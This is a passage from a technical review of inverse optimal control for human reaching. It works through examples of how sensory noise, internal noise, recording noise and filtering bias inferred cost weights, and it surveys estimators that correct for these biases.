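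Sensory noise is hard to recover because the demonstrator's filter compensates for it by giving noisy readings less weight. If the variance of a reading is already 100 times that of the prediction, the filter moves the estimate by only about 1 per cent of the discrepancy between them, so making the reading much noisier barely changes the estimate. In a short reach from a known starting point, the demonstrator probably has little need to sense position, particularly if they can also sense velocity.

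This explains how a demonstrator with a 14-metre error in sensing position could reproduce an ordinary reach. But the model would fail if an experimenter shifted the cursor during the reach, because a person with such poor position sense would hardly react, whereas real people correct for what they see. To learn about sensing, an analyst has to include movements that depend on sensory feedback.

By contrast, the method estimated the noise that grows with the command to within 3 per cent, because this noise affects both the averages and the variances, as in the one-step reach. Karg and colleagues conclude that this noise is the most important part of their model for reproducing the characteristic shape of the movement. The method also inferred some constant muscle noise, though the simulated demonstrator had none. Several sources of noise can produce similar variances, so the method has little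 information to tell them apart.

Matching variances one moment at a time also discards information about how errors at different moments are related. Suppose the hand's position has a variance of 0.01 after both the first and second steps. One demonstrator might correct 0.8 of each error and add noise with a variance of 0.0096, while another might correct only 0.4 and add noise with a variance of 0.0064. Both produce the same position variances, but in a one-step model their gains imply effort weights of 0.25 and 1.5. They differ in the correlation between their errors at the two moments, which is 0.2 for the first demonstrator and 0.6 for the second. Karg and colleagues recover part of this information by matching the variance of velocity. The likelihood of Schultheis and colleagues uses all of it, because it includes the probability of each step given the preceding ones.

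Despite this advantage, the likelihood might not have found all 24 parameters. Schultheis and colleagues estimated three weights with the noise given, so the difference between their small errors and the large errors in the 24-parameter problem reflects different tasks as well as different methods.

### A better search for the same fit

Some of the errors may have come from the search stopping early, since the score for one variance was only 0.965. *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (Karg, Hess and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaced the grid with a search that starts from many random points and follows the slope towards a better fit. To save time, it skips starting points close to a better one or to a solution already found.

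The method needs many starting points. In their test on the same reach, only 692 of 20,000 starts (3.5 per cent) led to the best fit. An analyst who runs a single search will therefore almost certainly end at an inferior solution, and may not notice, since many inferior solutions still score above 0.98. With 100 independent starts, the chance of reaching the best fit at least once is about 97 per cent.

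With suitable settings, the new search found the best fit in all ten runs and took an average of 36.6 minutes, compared with 1,194 minutes for the grid. Part of this 33-fold speedup may come from hardware, because the new search ran on sixteen processor cores, while the grid's time equals the 19.9 hours reported in 2022 for a computer with eight.

Karg and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the scoring function, the search will find the best fit if at least one starting point lies close enough to it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the search will recover the true weights. If the model is correct, every solution with a perfect score reproduces the averages and variances exactly, and there are infinitely many such solutions, if only because of the free scale. The 2023 test results include the scores and plots of the fitted averages and variances, but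 no comparison of the estimated weights with the true ones, so it's unclear how much of the fivefold error in the velocity weight was due to the old search and how much to the data.

One of the group's aims is to design machines that assist people, and good predictions may be enough for that. Researchers interested in the weights themselves need a stricter test of whether their method recovers known weights from simulated data of the same kind and amount as the real recordings.

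### What the methods inherit from Todorov's solution

All of these methods use Todorov's algorithm to compute what the demonstrator would do. With signal-dependent noise and imperfect sensing, that problem has no known exact solution. Unlike in the LQG model, the best gain and the best filter depend on each other. The algorithm starts with a guess for the filter, computes the best gain for it, then the best filter for that gain, and repeats until neither the gain nor the filter changes. It considers only filters that are linear and fixed in advance, so the demonstrator cannot adjust the filter to the course of a particular movement.

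Those restrictions seem to make little difference in a reach. Karg and colleagues compared the algorithm with two other approximate solutions for 20 sets of parameters. On average, one alternative raised the demonstrator's expected cost by about 1 per cent and the other lowered it by about 1 per cent. The largest change in any case was 7 per cent. But Karg and colleagues left out internal noise, as they had in an earlier study, which gave the reason that its characteristics are unexplored.

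Damiani, Anzai and colleagues (2024) report in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* that the algorithm has trouble with internal noise. Todorov's derivation assumes that the demonstrator's estimate is unbiased in the sense that whenever the estimate is 1, the true state is 1 on average. Damiani and colleagues show that this is generally false. An unusually large estimate is likely to be partly due to random error, so the true state tends to be smaller. In their example, the discrepancy was noticeable only for very large estimates when there was no internal noise, but it was much greater when internal noise was added.

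With internal noise, Todorov's algorithm corrects too much in the displaced-hand example. Here the muscles are noiseless, and the pushes, the sensory noise and K = 0.75 are the same as before. The demonstrator's estimate has a variance of 0.75, and internal noise adds 0.25, so an estimate of 1 now means that the hand is displaced by 0.75 on average. Todorov's algorithm assumes that the average displacement equals the estimate and corrects 0.8 of it, for an expected cost of 0.60. The best response is to correct only 0.6 of the estimate, for an expected cost of 0.55.

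Changing the filter as well lowers the cost further. The internal noise enters after the filter, so a demonstrator can reduce its effect by amplifying the sensory signal and responding more weakly to the resulting estimate. As the amplification grows, the cost approaches 0.40, its value without internal noise. The filter and the control gain therefore have to be chosen together even when neither the muscles nor the senses have signal-dependent noise, as Damiani and colleagues also find.

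Their own algorithm computes the expected cost for a given filter and gain from the means and covariances of the state and the estimate, then improves the filter and gain by gradient descent. It assumes that commands are a linear function of the estimate, but not that the estimate is unbiased. In a simulated reach where internal noise made up 10 per cent of the total noise, it lowered the expected cost by up to 90 per cent and produced qualitatively different movements.

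An inverse method built on Todorov's solution can infer the wrong effort weight for such a demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator corrects 0.6 of the estimate, as is optimal with K = 0.75 and the internal noise above. On average the hand then recovers 0.45 of each push. An analyst who knows all the noise levels but uses Todorov's solution expects a recovery of 0.75/(1 + r), where r is the effort weight, and so infers r = 0.67 instead of 0.25. If the demonstrator also exaggerates the sensory signal, the recovery rises towards 0.6 and the inferred weight falls towards 0.25. The bias again makes the demonstrator appear more averse to effort than they are, by an amount that depends on how they cope with internal noise.

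The tests described above can't detect this problem. Schultheis and colleagues simulated reaches with the same approximate solution that they used for inference, so any flaw in it affected the simulations and the inference equally.

People may behave more like Todorov's solution than like the better one. Inverse optimal control requires a model of what the demonstrator does, so the better controller is the right model only if the demonstrator has found it. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a movement practised for years and one learned in the laboratory. In the meantime, an analyst could fit the data with both solutions and check whether the inferred weights agree.

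Replacing the solution would not require a new inverse method. The likelihood of Schultheis and colleagues takes the gain and filter as inputs, and the remaining steps are the same however the analyst obtained the gain and filter. The joint equations for the state and the estimate do not assume that the estimate is unbiased.

### Priors, posteriors and computing time

All the estimates so far are single best values, which don't show how well the data determine each weight. A *posterior distribution* shows the range of weights that remain plausible given the data and a *prior*, which expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. In the 24-parameter reach, the posterior for the noise in sensing position would probably extend from a few centimetres up to whatever limit the prior imposed, showing that the recordings contain almost no information about it.

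Schultheis and colleagues leave this to future work. They expect that a unique best estimate will be hard to find with more parameters, and they suggest using priors and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from the posterior.

Priors on the noise are particularly useful because researchers can often measure it in other experiments, but the uncertainty in those measurements carries over to the inferred costs. In the earlier one-step reach with σ = 0.5, an analyst who doesn't know the camera's accuracy may not trust the recorded scatter, but the average still fixes r + qσ² at 0.5. If separate measurements put σ between 0.4 and 0.6, the effort weight lies between 0.14 and 0.34. Recording more reaches to the same target won't narrow this range, because the average determines only the sum r + qσ².

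Computing time is the main obstacle. Each evaluation of the likelihood requires solving the demonstrator's problem for one set of weights, which Schultheis and colleagues estimate takes about a second for a reach. A sampler that needed 10,000 evaluations would run for almost three hours per participant, and a more complicated body or more weights would take longer. The Gaussian approximation may also need checking for each new task. Schultheis and colleagues mention particle filters, which represent a distribution by many simulated samples, as a more accurate but slower alternative.

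An analyst who lacks the computing time for a full posterior can get an indication of the uncertainty by searching from many starting points. If solutions with nearly equal scores have very different effort weights, the data don't determine the effort weight. The inferior solutions that the 2023 search found are useful for this purpose if the analyst keeps them and reports them with the best one.

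More realistic demonstrators mainly complicate the first step, in which the analyst solves the control problem. If the demonstrator combines feedback with commands planned in advance, as in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, the planned part adds a known term to the command in the joint equations and changes the size of the signal-dependent noise. The analyst's belief about the demonstrator's belief evolves as before. But planned commands give the analyst another way to explain the average movement, so even more of the evidence about costs has to come from the spread and the corrections.

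## How recording noise and filtering bias the weights

The estimators described so far solve the demonstrator's control problem again for every set of candidate weights. Optimality-condition methods avoid this by measuring how far the recorded movement violates the mathematical conditions that every optimum satisfies, then choosing the weights that minimize the violation. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl formulated the approach this way in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*. It usually requires solving only one least-squares problem, which a computer does almost instantly. However, it treats every recorded position as a point on the optimal path, so any camera error directly affects the measured violation.

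### An optimality condition as a regression

In the one-step reach, the slope of the cost is zero at the best command, so q(u − 1) + r·u = 0. For a known u, this equation is linear in the weights q and r.

A longer movement supplies one such equation for each command at each moment. If x lists all the positions and commands, the general condition is

Σᵢ wᵢ∇φᵢ(x) + Σⱼ λⱼ∇hⱼ(x) = 0.

Here φᵢ is a feature, wᵢ its weight, and ∇ the slope with respect to each entry of x. The functions hⱼ are constraints on the movement, such as starting from rest or obeying the arm's dynamics. Each λⱼ is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the cost would change if the constraint were relaxed. The equation is the stationarity part of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend "the slope is zero" to problems with constraints. Pontryagin's principle gives the equivalent conditions for continuous-time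 control problems. The equation is linear in the weights and multipliers, so the analyst can write it as a known matrix times a vector of unknowns, set the product to zero and solve by least squares.

Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, write the optimality condition as a regression whose dependent variable is zero by definition. All the recording error therefore ends up in the explanatory variables, the slopes ∇φᵢ computed from the recorded movement. In an ordinary regression, the noise is in the dependent variable and averages out as the data grow. Here, Rickenbach and colleagues point out, plain least squares stays biased however many demonstrations the analyst collects.

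To exclude the all-zero solution, the analyst has to fix one weight, the sum of the weights, or the length of the weight vector. This choice only sets the scale of the inferred weights if the data are noise-free, but noise makes their relative sizes depend on it too.

### The same recordings, four different effort weights

Suppose the demonstrator always sends the command 0.8, and the camera adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. For a recorded command y, the violation is q(y − 1) + r·y. Over many recordings, the average of (1 − y)² is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, the average of y² is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, and the average of y(1 − y) is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

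If the analyst fixes the effort weight at 1, the least-squares estimate of the accuracy weight is 0.15/0.05 = 3.0 instead of the true 4, which overstates the relative importance of effort. If the analyst fixes the accuracy weight at 1, the estimate of the effort weight is 0.15/0.65 = 0.23 instead of the true 0.25, which understates the relative importance of effort. The table gives the results as effort weight divided by accuracy weight, whose true value is 0.25.

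| What the analyst fixes | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort weight = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy weight = 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Sum of squared weights = 1 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Sum of weights = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(With noise of 0.2, the two estimates behind the first two rows are an accuracy weight of 1.5 and an effort weight of 0.18.)

Recording noise makes the estimated weight too small, whichever weight the analyst estimates, so the weight fixed at 1 looks too important. Noise lowers the product in the numerator, because a recording that lies too far along makes y larger and 1 − y smaller. It also raises the sum of squares in the denominator. Fixing the effort weight causes a larger error because the denominator is then the squared undershoot, which is only 0.04 and grows by a quarter. With the other weight fixed, the denominator is the squared reach, 0.64, which grows by under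 2 per cent. The effect of noise therefore depends on its size relative to the undershoot, which is a small part of the movement.

At a noise level of 0.4, the numerator reaches zero. From the same recordings, an analyst who fixed the effort weight would conclude that the demonstrator does not care about the target, and one who fixed the accuracy weight would conclude that the demonstrator does not mind effort.

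Making the weights sum to 1 gives the right answer because the violation simplifies to y − q. The noise then adds the same amount whatever the weights are, and the best q is the average recording, 0.8. This convention does not always work. In the two-step reach, the demonstrator sends 4/9 twice and the true ratio of accuracy weight to effort weight is 4. Errors of 0.1 in each recorded command change the inferred ratio to 1.2 if the effort weight is fixed, 5.3 if the accuracy weight is fixed and 3.4 if the weights sum to 1. An error in either command changes the final position, which the accuracy weight multiplies in both equations. Shifting weight from accuracy to effort therefore reduces the violation caused by noise.

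In general, if H is the curvature matrix of the cost, a recording error e changes the slope by He. Noise therefore raises the average squared violation of the optimality condition by the noise variance times the sum of the squared entries of H, which biases the fit toward flat costs. Levine and Koltun's likelihood contains a term that favours steep costs and stops the weights from shrinking to zero. Optimality-condition methods have no such term, so only the normalization convention prevents this, and the choice of convention determines which weights shrink most.

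Averaging the recordings before computing the slopes would remove this bias in the one-step and two-step reaches, because the noise in an average shrinks with more recordings. But averaging requires many attempts at the same movement and discards the trial-to-trial corrections. The usual method instead adds up the violations of separate recordings, which leaves the bias in place.

The arithmetic is also the same if the camera is perfect and the errors of 0.1 come from the muscles, provided the analyst reconstructs the command from the movement. The analyst cannot tell from the recordings whether the errors came from the camera or the muscles.

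### A feedback gain from noisy positions

Recording noise can raise or lower an estimated gain. Suppose the demonstrator whose hand is pushed off course, and who corrects 0.8 of the displacement, now has perfect vision. The pushes have a variance of 1 and the camera errors have a variance of 0.25.

If the analyst logs the commands separately, for instance from a joystick, and regresses them on the recorded displacements, the estimated gain is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. Noise in the recorded displacements flattens the slope, which is the textbook errors-in-variables effect. The implied effort weight is 0.56, more than twice the true weight.

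More often, the analyst calculates the correction as the difference between two recorded positions. The camera error in the starting position then appears on both sides of the regression. A hand recorded too far out seems to move further back than it did, because the next recording does not repeat the error. The estimated gain becomes (0.8 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.84, and the effort weight 0.19. The same camera error therefore makes the inferred effort weight too high in one analysis and too low in the other.

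### The proof of inconsistency

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that minimising violations of the KKT conditions gives inconsistent estimates, which can converge to a wrong value as the data grow without limit. They proved the same for a related method based on a variational inequality, which states that no small permitted change would lower the cost.

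Their proof is a counterexample. Someone chooses a number x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + u)x, where u is a known input and θ is an unknown parameter whose true value is 10. The best choice is (θ + u)/2, capped at 10. Half the time u is 0 and the choice is 5. The other half u is 20 and the choice is capped at 10 instead of 15. Recording errors of plus or minus 1 produce the data 4, 6, 9 and 11 in equal shares. With unlimited data, the KKT estimate of θ converges to 6.59 and the variational-inequality estimate to 9.84.

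Recordings near the limit are the main source of the bias. A choice of exactly 10 can have a steep slope because the limit holds it back, and the multiplier accounts for the slope. A recorded 9 lies inside the limit, where the optimality conditions require both the multiplier and the slope to be zero. The slope at 9 is −(θ + 2), so a smaller θ reduces the violation. Aswani and colleagues explain the general problem similarly, noting that the method measures error by how suboptimal the recorded choices are, whereas noise displaces the choices themselves.

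Without the limit, the same method would have found θ = 10. The condition would be 2x − u − θ = 0, where the noise does not multiply θ, so the errors average out. The proof therefore shows only that the method can fail. Movement costs are more prone to bias than this example suggests, because their weights multiply the recorded positions and commands. The reach above gives a biased answer even without a limit.

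More data also did little to reduce the KKT method's error in the numerical tests. In one simulated problem with ten unknown parameters, its average error was 1.67 with ten observations and 1.58 with a thousand. Aswani and colleagues also predicted the temperature at which occupants of a university building set a thermostat. The KKT method's average squared prediction error stayed at about 2.2 (in degrees Fahrenheit squared) as the training data grew from 10 to 1,000 points, compared with about 1.3 for their own method, which fits the recorded choices directly. The occupants' true preferences are unknown, so this comparison tests prediction and not the accuracy of the weights.

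Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions*, extended the negative result to choices that are only approximately optimal before the recording noise is added, which is probably the usual case with people. For control problems, Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, concluded that methods based on violations of Pontryagin's principle have the same flaw and are not robust to noise in either the movement or the measurements. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, repeated the warning and, like Rickenbach and colleagues, proposed an estimator that removes the bias under stated assumptions.

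### What differentiation does to half a millimetre

In a reach that lasts under a second, the analyst rarely records accelerations or jerks directly. Cameras record positions, and the analyst computes the derivatives by subtracting neighbouring frames, which removes most of the movement but keeps the noise.

If x₋, x₀ and x₊ are positions in successive frames Δt apart, the acceleration is estimated as (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋)/Δt². When each position has an independent error with standard deviation s, the acceleration's error has standard deviation √6·s/Δt², since 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. Jerk uses four frames with coefficients 1, −3, 3 and −1, so its error is √20·s/Δt³. For a 30-centimetre minimum-jerk reach lasting 0.8 seconds, filmed at 100 frames a second with a position error of half a millimetre, the errors are about 12 m/s² in acceleration and 2,200 m/s³ in jerk, while the true peaks are about 2.7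 m/s² and 35 m/s³.

| Quantity | Peak in the real movement | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.30 m | 0.0005 m |
| Velocity | 0.70 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| Acceleration | 2.7 m/s² | 12 m/s² |
| Jerk | 35 m/s³ | 2,200 m/s³ |

The average squared jerk in the recording is about 20,000 times the true value. A method that matches the recorded feature totals, such as a maximum entropy model, would therefore give jerk a weight near zero, even though the demonstrator moved very smoothly.

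Noise affects optimality conditions even more. To check whether a movement minimises squared jerk, the analyst needs the slope of the summed squared jerk with respect to each position, which requires differencing the jerk three more times. For a minimum-jerk reach, the resulting sixth derivative is exactly zero, which makes the reach optimal. The value computed from the recording would be noise, with a standard deviation of about 15 billion m/s⁶.

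When acceleration and jerk are computed by differencing recorded positions, doubling the camera's frame rate multiplies the noise in acceleration by four and in jerk by eight, as long as the errors in neighbouring frames are independent. Errors that drift slowly, such as those from a marker sliding on the skin, grow much less, but averaging neighbouring frames does not remove them.

### Filtering as a hidden preference for smoothness

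Analysts therefore smooth their recordings with a low-pass filter, which keeps slow fluctuations and removes those above a cut-off frequency. Hand movements are mostly slow and camera noise contains every frequency, so a well-chosen cut-off removes most of the noise and little of the movement.

To see how the filter's cut-off affects the inferred weights, suppose the demonstrator follows a target that swings with amplitude 1. The cost is the squared distance from the target plus w times the squared acceleration, with w = 0.25. In units of time where the target's angular frequency is 1, the optimal movement has amplitude 1/(1 + w) = 0.8. At angular frequency ω the amplitude would be 1/(1 + wω⁴), which is smaller for faster targets because following them takes larger accelerations.

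Many movement scientists use a second-order Butterworth filter, run forwards and then backwards over the data to avoid delay. The two passes together multiply a swing at frequency ω by 1/(1 + ω⁴/c⁴), where c is the cut-off. This is the demonstrator's formula with 1/c⁴ in place of w, so filtering has the same effect on a recording as an extra dislike of acceleration in the demonstrator.

Camera noise then adds an oscillation at ten times the target's frequency, with an amplitude of 0.001. The analyst filters the recording, fixes the accuracy weight at 1 and chooses the smoothness weight that minimises the violation of the optimality condition.

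| Cut-off, as a multiple of the target's frequency | Inferred smoothness weight (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

Without a filter, noise a thousandth the size of the target's swing removes over 99 per cent of the smoothness weight. The optimality condition multiplies each swing by the fourth power of its frequency, so the fast noise counts 10,000 times over, and the fit can limit its effect only by reducing the weight. With a low cut-off, the filter flattens the real movement, and the analyst attributes the flattening to a preference for smoothness. A cut-off of 3.5 gives the right answer only because these two errors cancel. The best cut-off would change with more noise or a different true weight, and the analyst can't find it from the fitted result.

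The bias from too little filtering again depends on the convention. If the analyst fixes the smoothness weight at 1 and leaves the data unfiltered, the ratio is 0.27, slightly too high. Making the weights sum to 1, which worked in the one-step reach, gives 0.002. Too much filtering produces the same bias under all three conventions, with a ratio of 1.5 at the lowest cut-off, because the filtered movement is the optimal movement for a smoother demonstrator.

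Filtering causes a further problem when the research question is about noise. It removes fast corrections and muscle tremor, which are real movements, along with camera error at the same frequencies. This reduces the scatter that a likelihood method uses to separate muscle noise from effort. A filter that runs only forwards also delays the recording, and an unmodelled delay can look like reluctance to correct.

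### How studies have handled their data

Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, applied an optimality-condition method to nearly 800 standing jumps by 22 people to targets set at 55, 70 and 85 per cent of each person's longest jump. Eight cameras tracked 30 markers at 200 frames a second. An extended Kalman filter converted the marker data into joint angles, and a spline, a smooth curve through a limited number of points called knots, represented each angle. The analysis moved a 0.2-second window along the jump and inferred separate weights at each position, so the costs could change between take-off, flight and landing.

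The spline had 40 knots a second, one for every five frames, which is just above the four frames needed to compute jerk. It also acts as a filter, because it can't follow fluctuations faster than about 20 cycles a second. This filtering would not be enough for the 30-centimetre reach. Even if every knot averaged five frames with independent errors of half a millimetre, jerk computed from neighbouring knots would have noise of about 64 m/s³, nearly twice the real peak. The jump results were probably less noisy than this, because jumps involve much larger jerks and the Kalman filter had already smoothed the data.

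Westermann and colleagues tested how the scaling of features affects the weights. Their 17 features had different units, so they divided each by its range during the flight phase. When they used the range over the whole jump, the take-off or the landing instead, a single feature typically dominated and most of the others had negligible weight. They attribute this to the other phases providing unsuitable data for the flight. Part of the change would occur even in perfect recordings, because dividing a feature by a different number rescales its weight. In imperfect recordings, it also changes which weights the noise shrinks, and the two effects are hard to separate without simulating jumps with known weights. The finding that jumpers prioritise the height of the body's centre of mass at take-off and landing therefore depends partly on the choice of scaling. Comparisons between groups who were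 filmed and processed in the same way, such as experts and novices, are more reliable, but a group that moves faster would still have a different signal-to-noise ratio.

Simulations with known weights are less reassuring about the basic method. In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022) applied singular value decomposition to the matrix of the KKT equations at different noise levels. This finds the combinations of weights and multipliers that the matrix sends closest to zero, and measures how close they are. With perfect data from a well-posed problem, the matrix sends only the true combination to zero. Noise raises that combination's singular value above zero and rotates it towards others. If two features have similar slopes throughout the movement, a second combination fits almost as well as the true one, and a little noise is enough to swap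 them.

*Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2025) reports large errors in both weights and trajectories in simulations with only 0.1 degrees of noise in the joint angles. These errors are less surprising given that differencing at 100 frames a second turns 0.1 degrees of noise into about 2,400 degrees per second squared of noise in acceleration, ten times the peak acceleration of a smooth 60-degree rotation lasting 1.2 seconds.

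Bečanović and colleagues also observe that researchers who use these methods rarely solve the forward problem with the inferred weights to see whether the resulting movement resembles the recorded one. That check would expose the worst failures but miss milder ones. In the two-step reach, the recorded movements average 0.89. The ratio of 1.2 inferred with the effort weight fixed predicts a reach of 0.71, while the ratio of 3.4 predicts 0.87.

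Like noise, a wrong estimate of a limb's mass causes errors in the regressors, because it changes the computed torques and hence the slopes of any feature built on them. Averaging repeated recordings would not remove this error, because it is the same every time. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) tests its method on a simulated walker with noisy measurements, a wrong distribution of mass, a wrong walking speed and unnecessary features in the cost.

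In their own simulation, Bečanović and colleagues compared the recorded joint angles with those predicted by candidate weights, instead of measuring violations. They simulated a 1.2-second reach with a two-joint arm whose cost combined five features, and added noise of between 0.1 and 10 degrees to each joint. Few noise levels produced a significant error in the weights, and the error in the recovered trajectory grew only in proportion to the noise. At some levels the weights were wrong even though the trajectory was right, which they attribute to correlated features such as joint velocity and joint jerk. They fitted one recording at a time, so the test does not show how quickly those errors shrink with more data.

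## Estimators that correct for recording noise

Optimality-condition methods infer distorted costs because they apply the conditions to the recorded movement, including camera errors. An analyst can avoid this by solving the control problem to predict a noise-free movement and using the recording only for comparison.

### Matching the whole trajectory

In *trajectory matching*, the analyst picks candidate weights, solves the demonstrator's control problem with those weights and measures the squared difference between the predicted and recorded movements. The estimate is the set of weights that gives the smallest difference.

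In the one-step reach, the predicted reach is u = q/(q + r). If the demonstrator always reaches 0.8 and the camera adds errors with mean zero and variance s², the average squared difference is

(u − 0.8)² + s².

The noise term doesn't depend on the weights, so it raises the whole curve without moving its minimum. The prediction depends only on the ratio r/q, so the analyst can fix either weight. With camera errors of 0.4, minimising violations of the optimality condition implied that the demonstrator either ignored the target or didn't mind effort, depending on which weight the analyst fixed. Trajectory matching estimates r/q as 0.25 in both cases, with a standard error of about 0.06 after a hundred recordings.

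Trajectory matching compares predicted positions with measured positions, so the analyst does not need to compute accelerations or filter the data. In the swinging-target example, the fast camera noise adds the same amount to every candidate's misfit, and the inferred smoothness weight is 0.25 without a filter.

The same argument holds for longer movements if the camera's errors average zero, the model can predict the true movement, and no other ratio of weights produces that movement. If a marker's recorded reaches are all 1 per cent too short, the first condition fails and the inferred effort weight rises to 0.26, however many reaches the analyst records.

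The main drawback is computation, because the analyst has to solve the control problem again for every candidate. The search can also stall or stop in the wrong place. Even in the one-step reach, the misfit is concave in r above r = 0.875 and flattens out, so a search that starts at r = 100 meets a slope of about 0.00015 and barely moves. With several weights, the misfit can have many local minima, as Karg and colleagues found in their simulated reach.

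*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) describes a 2012 method by Hatz and colleagues that avoids solving the optimal control problem repeatedly. The method imposes the KKT or Pontryagin conditions as constraints on the predicted movement, then adjusts the weights and that movement together. Optimality-condition methods use the same conditions, but here they apply to a noise-free movement that the search is free to choose. Zhang and colleagues say that the combined problem is still hard to optimise, and that the consistent estimator of Aswani and colleagues has the same difficulty.

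### The starting point is also a recording

If every trial starts from a different position, the analyst needs a starting point for each prediction. Using the first recorded position, the obvious choice, brings back the errors-in-variables problem.

In the displaced-hand example, the pushes have variance 1 and the camera errors have variance 0.25. The demonstrator leaves 0.2 of each push uncorrected, but an analyst who predicts the final position from the recorded starting position estimates that only 0.16 remains. The analyst then infers an effort weight of 0.19, the same as when they subtracted one recorded position from the other.

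The remedy is to treat each true starting position as another unknown. For each trial, the fit estimates a start and an end that agree with the model and lie as close as possible to the recorded positions. This method, *total least squares*, allows for errors in every variable, while ordinary least squares allows for them only in the dependent variable. With unlimited data, total least squares estimates that 0.2 of the push remains, which gives the correct effort weight of 0.25.

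Total least squares succeeds because the camera's errors are equally large at the start and at the end. However, it has no separate term for errors added by the muscles. If the muscles also add an error of variance 0.25 to the final position, the estimated fraction of the push that remains is 0.26, and the inferred effort weight rises to 0.36.

### Estimating the clean commands along with the weights

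Rickenbach and colleagues apply these ideas to whole sequences of commands. They assume that every demonstration is the same ideal sequence plus noise, and they estimate that sequence and the cost weights jointly. They offer one method for noise whose distribution has a known form and another for noise whose distribution is unknown.

One Bayesian method for Gaussian noise infers the clean commands, the weights (with their Lagrange multipliers) and the noise covariance together. A combination of the three is probable if the recorded commands lie close to the clean ones, the clean commands nearly satisfy the optimality conditions, and all three fit the analyst's priors. The analyst chooses how strictly the optimality conditions must hold.

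A sampling algorithm draws cost weights given the current commands, then commands given those weights, then a noise covariance given those commands, and repeats. With linear dynamics and quadratic features, each draw comes from a standard distribution. Averaging the samples gives the noise covariance and a starting point for a final optimisation, which finds the most probable commands and weights that respect any limits on the movement. The sampler can also handle other known distributions, but the draws are then more complicated.

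When the distribution is unknown, Rickenbach and colleagues use total least squares to find the sequence that lies closest to all the demonstrations while satisfying the optimality conditions exactly. Deviations count for less in directions where the demonstrations scatter more. The algorithm estimates this scatter from the current solution, solves again and repeats. If the optimality conditions are enough to guarantee an optimum, this amounts to trajectory matching on commands, with the control problem written as constraints.

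Like a 2020 method by Menner and Zeilinger, which assumes Gaussian measurement noise, the method of Rickenbach and colleagues estimates the clean demonstration and the weights jointly. Rickenbach and colleagues say they contribute a principled way to set the parameters of the probabilistic model and a treatment of non-Gaussian noise.

Both estimates are provably consistent if the dynamics are linear, the features are quadratic, the limits on states and commands are linear inequalities, and the solver finds the global optimum. The total-least-squares proof also requires zero-mean noise. With nonlinear dynamics, the solver may stop at a local optimum, and consistency is no longer guaranteed.

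The proofs show that the true commands and weights minimise the objective in the limit of unlimited data, but not that they are the only minimiser. Setting all the weights to zero also satisfies the optimality conditions, and in the limit the prior no longer penalises that solution. The guarantee therefore also needs a convention that fixes the scale of the weights, and features whose effects can be distinguished in the movement.

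Rickenbach and colleagues tested the methods on three simulated systems, with noise of 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the average command and ten runs at each level. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the weights.

| System and true weights | Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper (10, 5, 7) | Least squares on KKT conditions | 2.38 | 1.41 | 2.89 |
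| | Joint estimate | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Steered bicycle (10, 10, 3, 3, 8, 5) | Least squares on KKT conditions | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| | Joint estimate | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Blood glucose (1, 0.1, 10) | Least squares on KKT conditions | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Joint estimate | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The joint estimate has the smaller error in every column, but the reasons seem to differ between systems. On the bicycle, the least-squares error stays at 3.2 while the noise quadruples, which would be odd if noise caused the error. The joint estimate also recovers the clean commands there no better than a plain average of the demonstrations does. Its more accurate weights probably come from something other than noise correction, such as the prior or the way the solver handles nearly ambiguous features.

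In the glucose model, where the commands are insulin doses, the joint estimate recovers the commands seven to eight times as accurately as the average does, but it improves the weights only modestly at the two lower noise levels. One of the true weights is 0.1, so an average error of about 0.1 gives little indication of whether the method recovered it. Insulin doses can't be negative, so the noise is not Gaussian and Rickenbach and colleagues used total least squares. However, the consistency theorem does not apply because the dynamics are nonlinear, and they report that the solver needed very careful tuning.

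The tables don't include the simpler method of averaging the demonstrations before applying the KKT conditions, which would also be consistent here as long as no command sits at its limit. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest this estimate as a starting point for their joint estimate, but the tables don't show how much the joint estimate improves on it. The improvement may be large where limits matter, because an average that falls slightly below a limit runs into the problem in Aswani and colleagues' counterexample.

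### Convex estimators for linear-quadratic models

For linear-quadratic models, Han Zhang, Axel Ringh and their collaborators have built estimators that need no starting guess, because the optimisation is *convex*, so any local optimum is also the global one. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) applies this approach to movements of limited duration.

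The displaced hand shows how it works. Fix the effort weight at 1, so that the true accuracy weight p is 4. Let x be the displacement before the command u and x′ the displacement after it. The lowest cost the demonstrator can achieve from x is p/(1 + p) times x², and so for any command

p·x′² + u² − (p/(1 + p))·x² ≥ 0.

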